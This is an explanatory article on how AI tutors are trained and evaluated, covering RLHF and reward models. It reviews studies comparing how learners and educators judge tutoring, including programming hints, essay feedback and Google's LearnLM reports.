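# Whose values define a good AI tutor: learners, educators and the choice of evaluators

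## How do people's judgments shape an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches through conversation. It answers questions, explains, sets exercises and points out mistakes. Such programs existed before ChatGPT, but their makers had to write every hint and feedback rule by hand. Newer ones run on large language models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that classifies 88 studies, notes that one page of instructions can now produce a fluent tutor and that some products already reach millions of students.

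A fluent AI tutor could teach in many ways, and people settle how it should teach when they write its instructions, choose between its answers, test it and decide whether to let children use it. Learners (school pupils, university students, adults studying alone) and educators (teachers, lecturers, professional tutors, specialists in teaching) have the greatest stake in the result. An evaluator, or rater, is anyone whose judgment is used to train, compare or choose a tutor.

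Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor to solve a homework problem, 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The tutor could give the full solution: multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtract 2x from both sides, then add 12 to both sides to get x = 17. Or it could give a hint, suggesting that the pupil first multiply out the left-hand side and write down the result. Which reply is more helpful?

Whether the hint or the solution is the better reply depends on who is asked, and when. A pupil's immediate answer measures perceived helpfulness. With nine more equations to finish before bed, the pupil may well prefer the solution. A maths teacher's scores on a rubric (a written list of criteria) measure pedagogical quality, meaning how well a reply follows stated principles of good teaching. The teacher may prefer the hint as scaffolding, temporary support that leaves the learner some work to do. A test a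 week later, in which the pupil solves a new equation without the tutor, measures a learning outcome. If the new question is of a different kind, such as a word problem that the pupil must first turn into an equation, the test measures transfer.

A hint about multiplying out a bracket doesn't help a pupil who has never seen it done, so giving a hint is not always the better way to teach. Researchers call the problem of when to give help and when to withhold it the assistance dilemma. A learner–educator gap exists when learners and educators differ systematically in how they judge the same teaching.

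### How a language model becomes a tutor

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it continues a question instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model from Meta prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers have to train such a model further before it answers questions, and more work is needed before it can teach.

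System instructions are the easiest way to shape an AI tutor and require no further training. They are directions that a developer or teacher gives the model before the learner starts writing, and they take precedence over the learner's later requests. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) separated hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as "use a motivating tone". OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode on system instructions. According to its *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote them with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts, accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could change them quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its models later. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) still described study mode as running on system instructions. When study mode works as intended, it gives a pupil a hint because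 a small group of people wrote that tutors should guide.

In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) describe their work at Google with Gemini 1.0, a model that Google has long since replaced. They found that instructions could make the model ask for a learner's grade level and adjust its vocabulary to match, but that most teaching was too nuanced to spell out. General training had also taught the model to resolve a request in one go, so it tended to revert to giving answers. Later that year the LearnLM team, working with a better model, was more positive about instructions and expected them to remain the main way for developers to specify how a tutor behaves.

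Developers can also train the model on example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict the tutor's words, piece by piece, until its own replies resemble them. Jurenka and colleagues used several sources of dialogue. They paid human learners and educators to hold lessons by text chat, but the lessons were uneven and included remarks such as "looks like our time is up". They also had two language models play tutor and learner, turned worked solutions to school maths problems into conversations, and asked teachers to write a few "golden conversations" that showed every behaviour they wanted. The human-written examples mostly conveyed manner, such as when to pause or encourage, while the synthetic ones filled gaps in substance, such as how to correct a mistake.

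Whoever writes these dialogues decides what good tutoring looks like, but an example shows only one acceptable reply, not how much worse another would have been. Adak and colleagues also cover a study in which training on student–tutor dialogue made a model less accurate and worse at reasoning.

To create preference data, an evaluator reads a question and two replies and picks the better reply, and the developer stores the question with the preferred and rejected replies. An existing benchmark scores tutors' replies on eight dimensions, including whether the reply locates the mistake, whether it reveals the answer and whether the learner can tell what to do next. Two replies can earn the same total and still differ in quality, so *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) collects people's choices between pairs of replies to find out which dimensions weigh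 most in an overall judgment.

These choices are judgments rather than facts about teaching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that people make them under particular instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. In tutoring, that last risk most affects learners, who are often the least able to spot the error.

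### From choices to a score

No developer can put a person behind every practice reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It is usually a language model with its output changed to a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For a single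 pair that many people have compared, if A won a share p of the comparisons, the fitted difference R(A) − R(B) is exactly ln(p / (1 − p)).

Now take some invented numbers for the homework question. Learners choose the hint 30% of the time and educators choose it 80% of the time. If educators make up a share a of the evaluators, and everyone's choice counts equally, the hint wins

0.3(1 − a) + 0.8a = 0.3 + 0.5a

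of the comparisons. With learners alone (a = 0) the hint's reward is 0.85 below the solution's. With educators alone (a = 1) it is 1.39 above. The favoured reply changes at a = 0.4, where learners still outnumber educators three to two, because the educators in this example are further from an even split than the learners are.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The tutor produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the scores are based on human choices, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tutor close to how it behaved before this step. The reward model only approximates the evaluators' judgments, so too much training against it produces replies that score well but aren't good.

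The strength of the penalty determines how far a narrow majority carries. In the usual set-up, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the tutor's starting odds of giving the hint by exp(d / β), where d is the reward difference and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2, and the tutor starts out giving the hint and the solution equally often and nothing else:

| Share of educators (a) | Hint wins | Reward difference | Tutor gives the hint |
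|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | +1.39 | 99.9% |

The tutor gives hints 12% of the time when one in five evaluators is an educator, and 88% of the time when three in five are. This difference comes entirely from whom the developer recruits, since no evaluator's opinion has changed.

In the middle row, the reward difference is zero, which would normally suggest that people find the replies equally good, yet both groups have a clear preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it is simple to fit, and that using it does not imply human values are really a single number. Counting every choice equally is also only one way to combine the groups' preferences.

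Real preference data may not even record the disagreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, set the pattern for RLHF in language models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. The researchers acknowledged that the model had absorbed the preferences of the contractors, of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and indirectly of the customers whose requests OpenAI used.

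In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether to collect preferences about AI tutors from learners, educators or both. A few months later, the LearnLM team asked raters to label how well each reply followed the system instructions for that conversation, rather than which reply taught better. Google trained a reward model on these labels, and reinforcement learning then improved the tutor's ability to follow such instructions much more than example dialogues had. A teacher can therefore choose whether the tutor gives hints or worked solutions. This approach is sensible for a company that sells to many kinds of school, but it lets whoever writes the instructions decide how the tutor teaches, and that is rarely the learner.

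Developers now combine RLHF with other training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This does little to settle the homework case, because a checker can confirm that x = 17 but can't assess a hint that contains no answer. Only 15 of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' survey trained a model specifically for tutoring, and many of the methods they describe use other models in place of human evaluators. Some generate the preferences artificially. Others reward a reply if a simulated student seems likely to get the next step right. In one such experiment, rewarding immediate success made the tutor give away more solutions, while stricter teaching rules meant that fewer simulated students finished the problem. Adak and colleagues conclude that none of these substitutes is neutral and that a developer's choice among them helps shape the tutor.

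### Where else judgment enters

People's judgments shape an AI tutor through its training and through the choice of who writes the rubric, who plays the learner in tests, who rates the result, who chooses the measure of success and who approves release.

Google's 2024 rubric drew on research on learning and on workshops with 60 learners and 34 educators. The workshops were a form of participatory design, which gives a system's future users a say in how it works. Teachers then helped turn the principles into behaviours that a rater could look for. Governments write rubrics too. England's Department for Education, in *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), expects products for learners to start with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. A first reply that gives the full solution to the pupil's equation breaks that rule, whatever the pupil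 thinks of it. But Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) traces the idea to a "schools mode" that pupils themselves had raised in a consultation, so the rule is not simply a case of adults overruling children.

Testing a tutor requires someone to talk to it. Real learners give the most valid conversations, but they are hard to recruit, and trying out a poor tutor on them is hard to justify. Developers therefore often use role-play evaluation, in which an adult, often an educator, acts as a learner. Jurenka and colleagues note that an expert can simulate a conversation on an advanced topic but may never ask naive questions, whereas a novice may really be learning but is less likely to doubt what the tutor says. In Google's later LearnLM evaluations, educators played the learners and other educators rated the transcripts.

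The same 2024 report held that learners are easier to recruit but cannot always judge teaching or accuracy, and that educators give the most valid judgments of pedagogy. The claim about educators was a premise of Google's design and needs its own evidence. An automatic judge, a language model that scores replies in place of a person, avoids the need to recruit raters, but someone still has to write its criteria. OpenAI now uses automatic graders to score whether a learner reached a goal and whether the conversation followed strong teaching principles.

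At the other extreme, a tutor could adapt to each learner's choices. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests methods for doing this, using a language model to simulate students' preferences. The paper warns that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning, and it recommends combining preferences with measures of learning.

How effective an AI tutor appears can depend on which measure its developer chooses. OpenAI gave more than 300 college students either study mode or ordinary online resources before two exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in relative terms in microeconomics, but the difference in neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance. Most research doesn't measure learning at all. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 offered evidence at least as strong as a rating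 of pedagogical quality, but only ten measured what human learners had learned, and one tested transfer or delayed recall.

The developer first decides whether to release an AI tutor, and a release can reach many classrooms at once. In November 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was bringing Guided Learning, its step-by-step tutoring mode, to Google Classroom and Search. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the Classroom launch was global and that Google tightened school pupils' default access to its AI tools at the same time. Developers' interests may differ from learners'. The InstructGPT paper gives the example of a business customer who wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

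Schools then choose which products to use, often with little evidence that they work. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes a review by the nonprofit EdReports of ten suppliers of teaching materials. Only one supplier provided third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning.

Parents usually have no formal role in shaping an AI tutor, and some have objected from outside the process. Keierleber (2026), in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, describes the company's new safety and privacy commitments alongside a campaign by New York parents for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms. These parents object to having the tutor there at all, and a rater who must pick the better of two AI replies cannot record that objection.

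## Do learners and educators rate the same tutoring differently?

The disagreement between learners and educators in the homework example was invented, and only a few studies have asked both groups to judge the same AI output. In these studies the two groups did judge it differently, but in the most detailed one, much of the disagreement had little to do with how much help a tutor should give.

### Programming hints at the University of Michigan

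Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, studied a four-week online Python course in a master's programme. Students whose code didn't work could request a hint of one or two sentences, up to three times per question, and could then rate it as helpful or unhelpful. The hints came from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Of the 74 students, 34 asked for hints, and they rated 139 of the 158 they received.

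After the course, two experts with long experience teaching Python assessed the same hints together. They used four yes-or-no criteria: whether a hint was correct, gave useful information, left the student to work out the fix, and was easy to understand. A hint that failed any of these counted as low-quality.

| | Experts: high-quality | Experts: low-quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: helpful | 68 | 11 | 79 |
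| Students: unhelpful | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Total | 105 | 34 | 139 |

Students and experts agreed on 68 + 23 = 91 hints, or 65.5%. That sounds respectable, but two evaluators who each approve of most hints will often agree even if neither of them reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Students approved of 56.8% of the hints and experts of 75.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve of 0.568 × 0.755 = 42.9% of hints and both would reject 0.432 × 0.245 = 10.6%, so they would agree on 53.5% by chance. Kappa measures how far the real agreement goes beyond that, as a share of how far it could go:

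κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.655 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so the students and experts were about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The experts approved of 26 more hints than the students did, and with those totals the highest possible kappa is 0.60.

The experts' judgments still partly predicted the students'. Students found 65% of the expert-approved hints helpful, against 32% of the hints that the experts rejected. But if a developer relied on the experts alone, students would find more than a third of the hints they received unhelpful.

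The natural comparison for a kappa of 0.26 is how often two Python teachers agree with each other, but the study has no such figure because its two experts settled each rating jointly. Educators' own help is also fallible. In a later study by the same group, described in *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), students could ask a human instructor for feedback when the AI hint fell short, and the instructors' feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time.

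### Why students rejected hints that experts approved

In 37 of the 48 mismatches, the experts approved and the student did not. Phung and colleagues examined these 37 cases to look for reasons.

In ten of them, the hint was correct and left the student something to do, but the student seemed to want more detail. This is the conflict in the homework example. The rubric counted withholding the fix as a merit, so a hint could pass for the same reason the student disliked it.

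Another 16 hints failed in a different way. Eight did not address what the student was worried about, and four added nothing to a hint the student had already received. Two dealt with a small bug when the student had written nothing or had taken a completely wrong approach. The last two criticized the code as unfinished when the student was on the right track and needed to be told so.

One student, for instance, had to write a function that loaded every Excel file in a folder and combined the data. The student's program opened a single file, and the hint was a question about whether the file path was correct. That was a fair comment on the code, but the student had typed a note before asking for help, about how to merge the sheets when one of the files had only one. The system did not pass such notes to GPT-4. When the researchers added the note to the request, the new hint dealt with the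 single-sheet file.

Teachers are unlikely to value a hint for answering the wrong question or repeating the last one. The experts approved of these hints because their rubric compared the hint with the program, while the problem lay in what the student was thinking or in the previous exchange. The experts lacked that information, or at least a criterion that required them to use it. Phung and colleagues added four criteria to the rubric, covering the student's main concern, earlier hints, the most important bug and the student's progress. Experts who used the longer rubric rated all 16 hints as low-quality, as the students had.

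If the new criteria changed no other verdict, agreement would rise to 77% and kappa would double to 0.52. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers derived the criteria from these same 16 cases. They also warn that more of the other hints, including some that students liked, might fail under the longer rubric.

They found no reason for the remaining 11 cases. Disagreement over how much help to give therefore accounts for between 10 and 21 of the 139 hints (7% to 15%). The 11 hints that only students liked add little to that count, because most were partly wrong and the students had probably used the correct part to fix their bugs.

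The students were adults on a master's course who had chosen to ask for hints, and each gave about four ratings on average, so the percentages are rough. Younger pupils with compulsory homework might well ask for answers more often. Still, the two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Developers can address hints that miss the point by showing evaluators what the student wrote beforehand, or by asking the student, but more information won't resolve disagreement over whether a student who wants the fix should get it.

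Phung and colleagues cite older education research with similar findings. Students did not always prefer the teaching that would benefit them most, and experts were better at recommending how to learn. But students were better at judging how demanding a task would feel, which experts could misjudge.

### Feedback on English essays

A much larger study found almost no relation between the two groups' judgments, although its evidence is weaker than its size suggests. For *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 university students learning English. Three systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o to correct the drafts and produced nearly 145,000 comments on the students' errors. One system explained each correction by filling in fixed templates. The "simple" system had GPT-4o write the explanations freely, and the "atomic"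 system had it write a separate comment for every edit. Students could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any comment, and four experienced English teachers rated a sample of 581 comments.

On average, the teachers gave 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students had liked, 3.83 to those they had disliked, and 4.04 to those they had opened without reacting. The differences are in the expected direction but are small enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure different things.

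That may be so, but there is very little data from the students. Half of them never opened the feedback. Those who did left 597 ratings, about three for every hundred comments they viewed, and 92% of the ratings were likes. With so few dislikes, only a strong relation between the students' and teachers' ratings would have been detectable. The teachers also disagreed with each other. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance, much like kappa. Ratings that vary this much between teachers cannot closely match anyone else's. When Coyne and colleagues discussed the ratings with the teachers, some kept their opposing ratings and explained why, so part of the variation came from real differences of opinion about teaching.

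Comparing whole systems instead of single comments gives a slightly different picture:

| System | Teachers' average rating | Students' ratings that were likes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.14 | 90.0% |
| Simple | 4.51 | 95.2% |
| Atomic | 4.36 | 93.1% |

Both groups ranked the simple system first and the template system last. Teachers marked the template system down heavily, and one likely reason is that only 28% of its comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with 98% or more for the other systems. Students rated the three systems about the same. When they explained why they disliked a comment, they always said that it was wrong or that it highlighted the wrong words, faults that teachers also look for.

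Learners can also like feedback for reasons other than its quality. Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, had experts score 979 pieces of feedback, some written by people and some by AI, and compared the scores with the opinions of 472 science and engineering students. By the experts' rubric, the AI feedback was about as good as the human feedback. The students' opinions depended more on how credible they thought the provider was than on the quality the experts saw. Learners' ratings can therefore reflect beliefs about the provider as well as relevant knowledge that experts miss, as in Michigan, which is a reason to ask learners why they gave a rating.

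### The "preference–pedagogy gap"

In a pilot at the University of Ljubljana, described in *Custom Generative Artificial Intelligence Tutors in Action*, Gabrovšek and Rihtaršič (2025) built seven versions of a tutor for an electrical engineering lab. All seven ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that has since been replaced, and differed only in their system instructions. One followed a fixed template (term, definition, example, common mistake), one reasoned step by step before answering, one asked Socratic questions and gave no direct answer, and one turned every question into a quiz. The researchers picked six questions that students had asked in the lab, and students ranked the seven replies to each from 1 (best) to 7.

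The template version had the best average rank, 2.76. The Socratic version averaged 5.69 and the quiz 5.93. But the researchers thought the Socratic and step-by-step versions did most to develop reasoning, and they called the difference between the rankings and their own view a consistent preference–pedagogy gap.

Seven students produced these rankings. The two authors, who had designed the tutor, served as the educators and judged its teaching quality through discussion, without a scoring rubric. The results are also less uniform than the phrase suggests. Students ranked the step-by-step version first on the one question about underlying concepts, and its average rank of 3.50 over all six questions was close to the leaders'. Most of the gap comes from the Socratic version, which may not have had a fair test. The researchers scripted neutral student replies to continue its dialogues, so the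 students read these conversations rather than taking part in them. The pilot offers a useful name for the gap and a plausible hypothesis, but it can't show how common the gap is.

The same person can also judge tutoring differently depending on the question. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), the learners were university instructors using a chatbot to improve their own teaching. One version questioned them Socratically, and the other gave long narrative answers. Only 39% of the instructors gave matching answers when asked which version they preferred and which had taught them more. Many liked the narrative version but said they learned more from the Socratic one. Some of the apparent gap between learners and educators may therefore come from asking students what they like and teachers what is good for students.

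### What students do with a tutor

Ratings record the opinions of relatively few students, while conversation logs cover everyone who used the tutor. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between university students and AI tools. Four hundred came from optional tools built for teaching, and the other hundred from StudyChat, an unrestricted assistant that a computer science course encouraged students to use for all their work. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the students' messages as exploratory, such as asking why something happens, or as seeking a solution.

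Students mainly sought answers in 66.5% of conversations with teaching tools and 92% of those with StudyChat. They mainly explored in 15.5% and 2%, respectively.

However, "seeking an answer" includes many kinds of request. The tool with the lowest score for learning orientation was for quizzing medical science students on past exam questions, so asking it for the next question was the proper way to use it. Kobler and colleagues also write that students pasted in assignment questions word for word when the assistant was part of the course. But two of the researchers read a sample of conversations and saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of them, which showed that the automatic measure had exaggerated the problem.

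According to the paper, 49% of students ignored the tutor's hints, 21% rephrased their question to get round them and 18% asked outright for the answer. These shares probably describe only the occasions when students avoided a hint, because the overall resistance score was about 0.23, on a scale where ignoring every hint scores 0.5 and demanding the answer every time scores 1. Students who ignored a little under half of the hints and accepted the rest would get that score.

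Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course deploys a tool predicts students' use of it better than their preferences or the tool's design do. With the optional tools, between 41% and 60% of a semester's use fell in a single week, usually around an exam. Use of StudyChat had no such spikes. One biochemistry course gave the same students two tutors in turn, and their resistance score doubled from 0.16 with a flexible tutor to 0.33 with a stricter one. The researchers caution that the stricter tutor came later in the semester, when students were more tired and closer to their exams. StudyChat also differed from the other tools in subject, students and rules all at once. The study shows that context matters, but not that it matters more than preference, because nobody asked the students what they preferred or why. In *How Do Students Really Use Generative AI While Learning?*, Karidi, Amir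 and Roll offer some support for the role of context. They examined more than 15,000 interactions by 821 students in six courses and found recurring patterns of use that differed between learning contexts.

Kobler and colleagues examined 100 conversations from an English writing course in which students had rated each reply. Satisfaction was unrelated to whether the student was exploring or seeking answers, perhaps because students in both situations were getting what they had asked for.

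A short, businesslike exchange isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 309 cybersecurity students who sent 142,526 queries to a Socratic tutor. Students who kept their conversations short, and those who led the conversation with their own targeted questions, completed more challenges than those who repeatedly pasted in code and error messages. Students can complete a challenge without learning from it, but Kobler and colleagues' engagement score weights conversation length most heavily, so the short conversations would have scored lower on it.

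### Which feedback do students find helpful?

Another behavioural measure is whether students act on what the tutor tells them. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, using 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. A GPT-4 tutor commented on each submission that failed a test. The researchers measured what share of each comment's sentences influenced the student's next edit and, of the advice students used, how much they applied correctly. They also scored every comment on eight teaching criteria, and students rated about 3,900 of the comments.

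Both behavioural measures were associated with higher ratings. Other things being equal, the odds that a student rated a comment helpful were about 1.5 times as high when the student used all of it as when they used none. After accounting for behaviour, only two teaching criteria were clearly related to the ratings. Comments that gave correct, relevant guidance were rated higher, while those that identified a mistake were rated lower, perhaps because students already knew from the failed test that something was wrong and wanted to know how to fix it.

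Niousha and colleagues argue that behaviour is more closely tied to perceived helpfulness than pedagogical quality is, but their results support a weaker claim. On a measure where 0 means no improvement over guessing, a model that predicted ratings from the teaching criteria scored 0.0048, and one that used behaviour scored 0.0047. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.0064, which leaves most of what makes a student call a comment helpful unexplained. The link between ratings and correct edits is also partly built in, because the top rating on the students' scale was "helpful, all fixed".

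The study provides little evidence about educators' opinions, since GPT-4.1 scored the teaching quality and people checked a sample of only 20. Withholding the answer had no clear effect on students' ratings, but nearly all the comments withheld it, so the comparison depends on the few that didn't. Students correctly applied more of the advice in those few comments, which the researchers attributed to copying.

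### Does behaviour under a deadline reveal a learner's values?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. By that logic, a pupil who keeps asking for the solutions to equations late at night wants a tutor that gives solutions, and an educator who insists on hints is overruling the pupil's values.

*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 physics students at Virginia Tech, who were asked how often they used language models for various purposes and how often they thought they should, to learn best. 53% used the models to get solutions to problems more than they thought best, and 4% did so less. 59% used them to generate practice problems less than they thought best. 65% agreed that deadline pressure would lead them to use a language model, and 71% agreed that convenience would. Many of these students would agree with their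 teachers about what helps them learn.

The late-night choice was not necessarily a mistake. The survey asked about learning, but students also care about sleep, marks, jobs and their other courses. A student can believe that a hint teaches more, take the solution anyway, and stand by that decision the next morning. A choice made under a deadline shows how a learner traded learning against time on that occasion, but it is weak evidence of what the learner thinks good teaching is. An answer given on a calm afternoon in class is also weak evidence of what the learner will want the night before an exam.

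Students' opinions and behaviour can both change quickly. After two class sessions on how language models work and affect learning, 75% of the physics students who answered a second survey said that they took solutions from the models too often. Only 42 students answered the second survey, anonymously, so some of the rise may reflect which students remained. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), students who had used language models on their early assignments did worse in the first midterm than students who had not. Most then seemed to change how they used the models without being told to. A developer who trained a tutor on their choices from those first weeks would have preserved habits that the students were about to drop.

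The same request can also have different motives. In 1981, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished instrumental help-seeking, which means asking for just enough help to carry on with a task, from executive help-seeking, which means getting someone else to do it. Studies of older tutoring software found plenty of executive help-seeking, with students clicking through hints until the program revealed the answer. But it is often impossible to tell from a chat log which kind of help a student wanted. A student who writes "just tell me the answer" may want to avoid the work, or may have finished it and want to check. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined 9,490 tutoring conversations and found that students using real chatbots often passed over the tutor's questions and pursued their own. They argue that this often reflects a different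 learning goal and need not be harmful. They add that ignoring a chatbot is easy because, unlike ignoring a teacher, it does not seem rude.

Educators can misread such requests. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) reports what students and educators thought of CoSMoAgent, a tutor that withheld answers. One student recalled a week when the group was "very lost" and asked to be walked through the task, but "all [CoSMoAgent] did was ask us questions". Educators attributed complaints like this to impatience. One said students often just want the right answer so they can "check the box and move on". But these students may have been too lost to use a guiding question. That would be a failure of scaffolding, like the Michigan hints that missed the point. The educators still had a point, because some students who gave up on getting answers turned to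 their partners and worked out a solution together.

The disagreement between learners and educators seems fairly narrow. *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a study of computer science education, found that students and instructors broadly agreed about using language models to look things up and to reflect on their work, but disagreed about tasks where the model could give the answer directly. Instructors wanted tutors to hold back by default on these tasks, but in a friendly or game-like way, because a student who finds the tutor too strict can switch to a model that just gives the answer.

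## What did Google find when educators judged its tutors from different roles?

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google's LearnLM team published three reports on its AI tutors. For each report, some people held conversations with the tutors, and others read the transcripts and judged the teaching. In the later two, educators did both jobs, so the results offer evidence on whether educators judge tutors differently when they act as learners. Newer models have since replaced all the models Google tested.

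### Who is fit to judge a tutor?

In the first report, from May 2024, Jurenka and colleagues listed the choices that face anyone who evaluates a tutor, with the advantages and drawbacks of each option. Two of the choices concern people:

| Choice | Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to the tutor? | Real learners | Strong validity | Hard to recruit; no control over how they use the tutor; hard to justify giving them a poor one |
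| | Role-players | Easy to recruit; always available; consent to the test and get paid | Questionable validity |
| | Researchers | Always available | Questionable validity; possible bias |
| Who rates the tutor? | Learners | Easier to recruit | Cannot always judge teaching or accuracy |
| | Educators | Most valid judgments of teaching | Harder to recruit |

By this account, the only reason to ask learners for ratings is that they are easier to find. Jurenka and colleagues also noted that the two groups see a good reply differently, and that learners use a tutor while educators decide whether to bring it into lessons. Educators' role in that decision gives a company good reason to want their approval, but it doesn't make their judgments more accurate. The table also omits what learners may know better, such as whether a hint dealt with their actual problem, which the experts in the Michigan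 programming course often could not see.

The report's data raise a doubt about educators' ratings. Educators rated tutors' messages on nine teaching behaviours, and Google counted a message only if at least three of them had rated it. Agreement was moderate on whether the tutor explained concepts clearly (about 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and on whether it kept the learner participating (0.55 to 0.66). Agreement was lowest on matters that a learner knows first-hand. It was close to zero on whether the tutor identified the learner's goal, sparked the learner's interest or responded to the learner's motivation, although scores can also fall this low when nearly all the ratings are the same.

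### Learners and educators in May 2024

The "learners" in this report were people whom Google hired for £15 an hour through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. Each chose an educational video from a list and spent 45 minutes trying to master the material with a tutor. Some used LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 that Google had trained for teaching. Others used Gemini 1.0 itself, with tutoring instructions that outside researchers had published. Afterwards they answered seven questions about the tutor.

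Google compared scores from 33 learners who used Gemini with scores from 27 who used LearnLM-Tutor. LearnLM-Tutor did better on most of the averages, but the only statistically significant difference was that its learners felt more confident that they could independently apply what they had learned.

Educators appeared far more decisive. In a separate test, graduate-level specialists played learners in their own subjects and worked through the same scenario with both tutors. Educators then compared the conversations, making 189 comparisons on each of five criteria. They preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four: overall teaching, resemblance to an excellent human tutor, understanding the student and helping the student. They had no preference on accuracy.

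Sample size may explain much of the apparent disagreement between learners and educators (one question out of seven against four out of five). A study comparing 33 scores with 27 will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect in education, while 189 direct comparisons can detect much weaker preferences. The two groups also judged different conversations.

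Educators rated the learners' conversations message by message, and the clear advantage they found for LearnLM-Tutor was that it did more to keep the learner involved. Jurenka and colleagues described this pattern as similar to the one in the learners' own judgments.

Another part of the report comes closer to a fair comparison. Google asked people with no particular teaching expertise to have each tutor quiz them on a topic and then choose the better tutor. Educators read the same conversations and also chose. The quiz-takers preferred LearnLM-Tutor by 2.13 to 1, and the educators by 2.11 to 1. In both groups, LearnLM-Tutor won about 68% of the comparisons that had a winner.

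The first report gives little support to the idea that learners want one kind of tutor and educators another. The groups did differ in how much improvement they saw. Over five successive versions of the tutor, educators' average score for its teaching rose from 0.57 to 0.94, while learners' overall score rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. These scores are on different scales, however, and learners' confidence in solving similar problems alone rose from 0.57 to 0.86, a large change that a general question about the tutor's quality would not have shown.

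The analysis may also have left out some of the least satisfied learners. Google collected 179 conversations and discarded 77, 60 because educators had marked them as poor and 17 because they had fewer than ten messages. Some of the short conversations may have come from learners who lost patience with the tutor's questions, or who got an answer and left.

The only people in the report who used LearnLM-Tutor on a real course were 74 students learning to program at Arizona State University. Google interviewed ten of them, and nine preferred the tutor to other sources of help, mainly because it replied at once. Faculty wanted it to respond to quiz questions by pointing to course resources or giving pseudocode, an outline of a program in ordinary language. A tutor can satisfy both groups, since it can give an outline immediately.

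### When Google made its tutor withhold less

In Google's early design sessions, educators and learners both asked for a tutor that didn't give too much away. The team trained its early versions that way, but then received complaints that the tutor slowed people down and frustrated them with needless questions, so it steered later versions away from withholding answers. Jurenka and colleagues do not record whether the complaints came from learners or educators.

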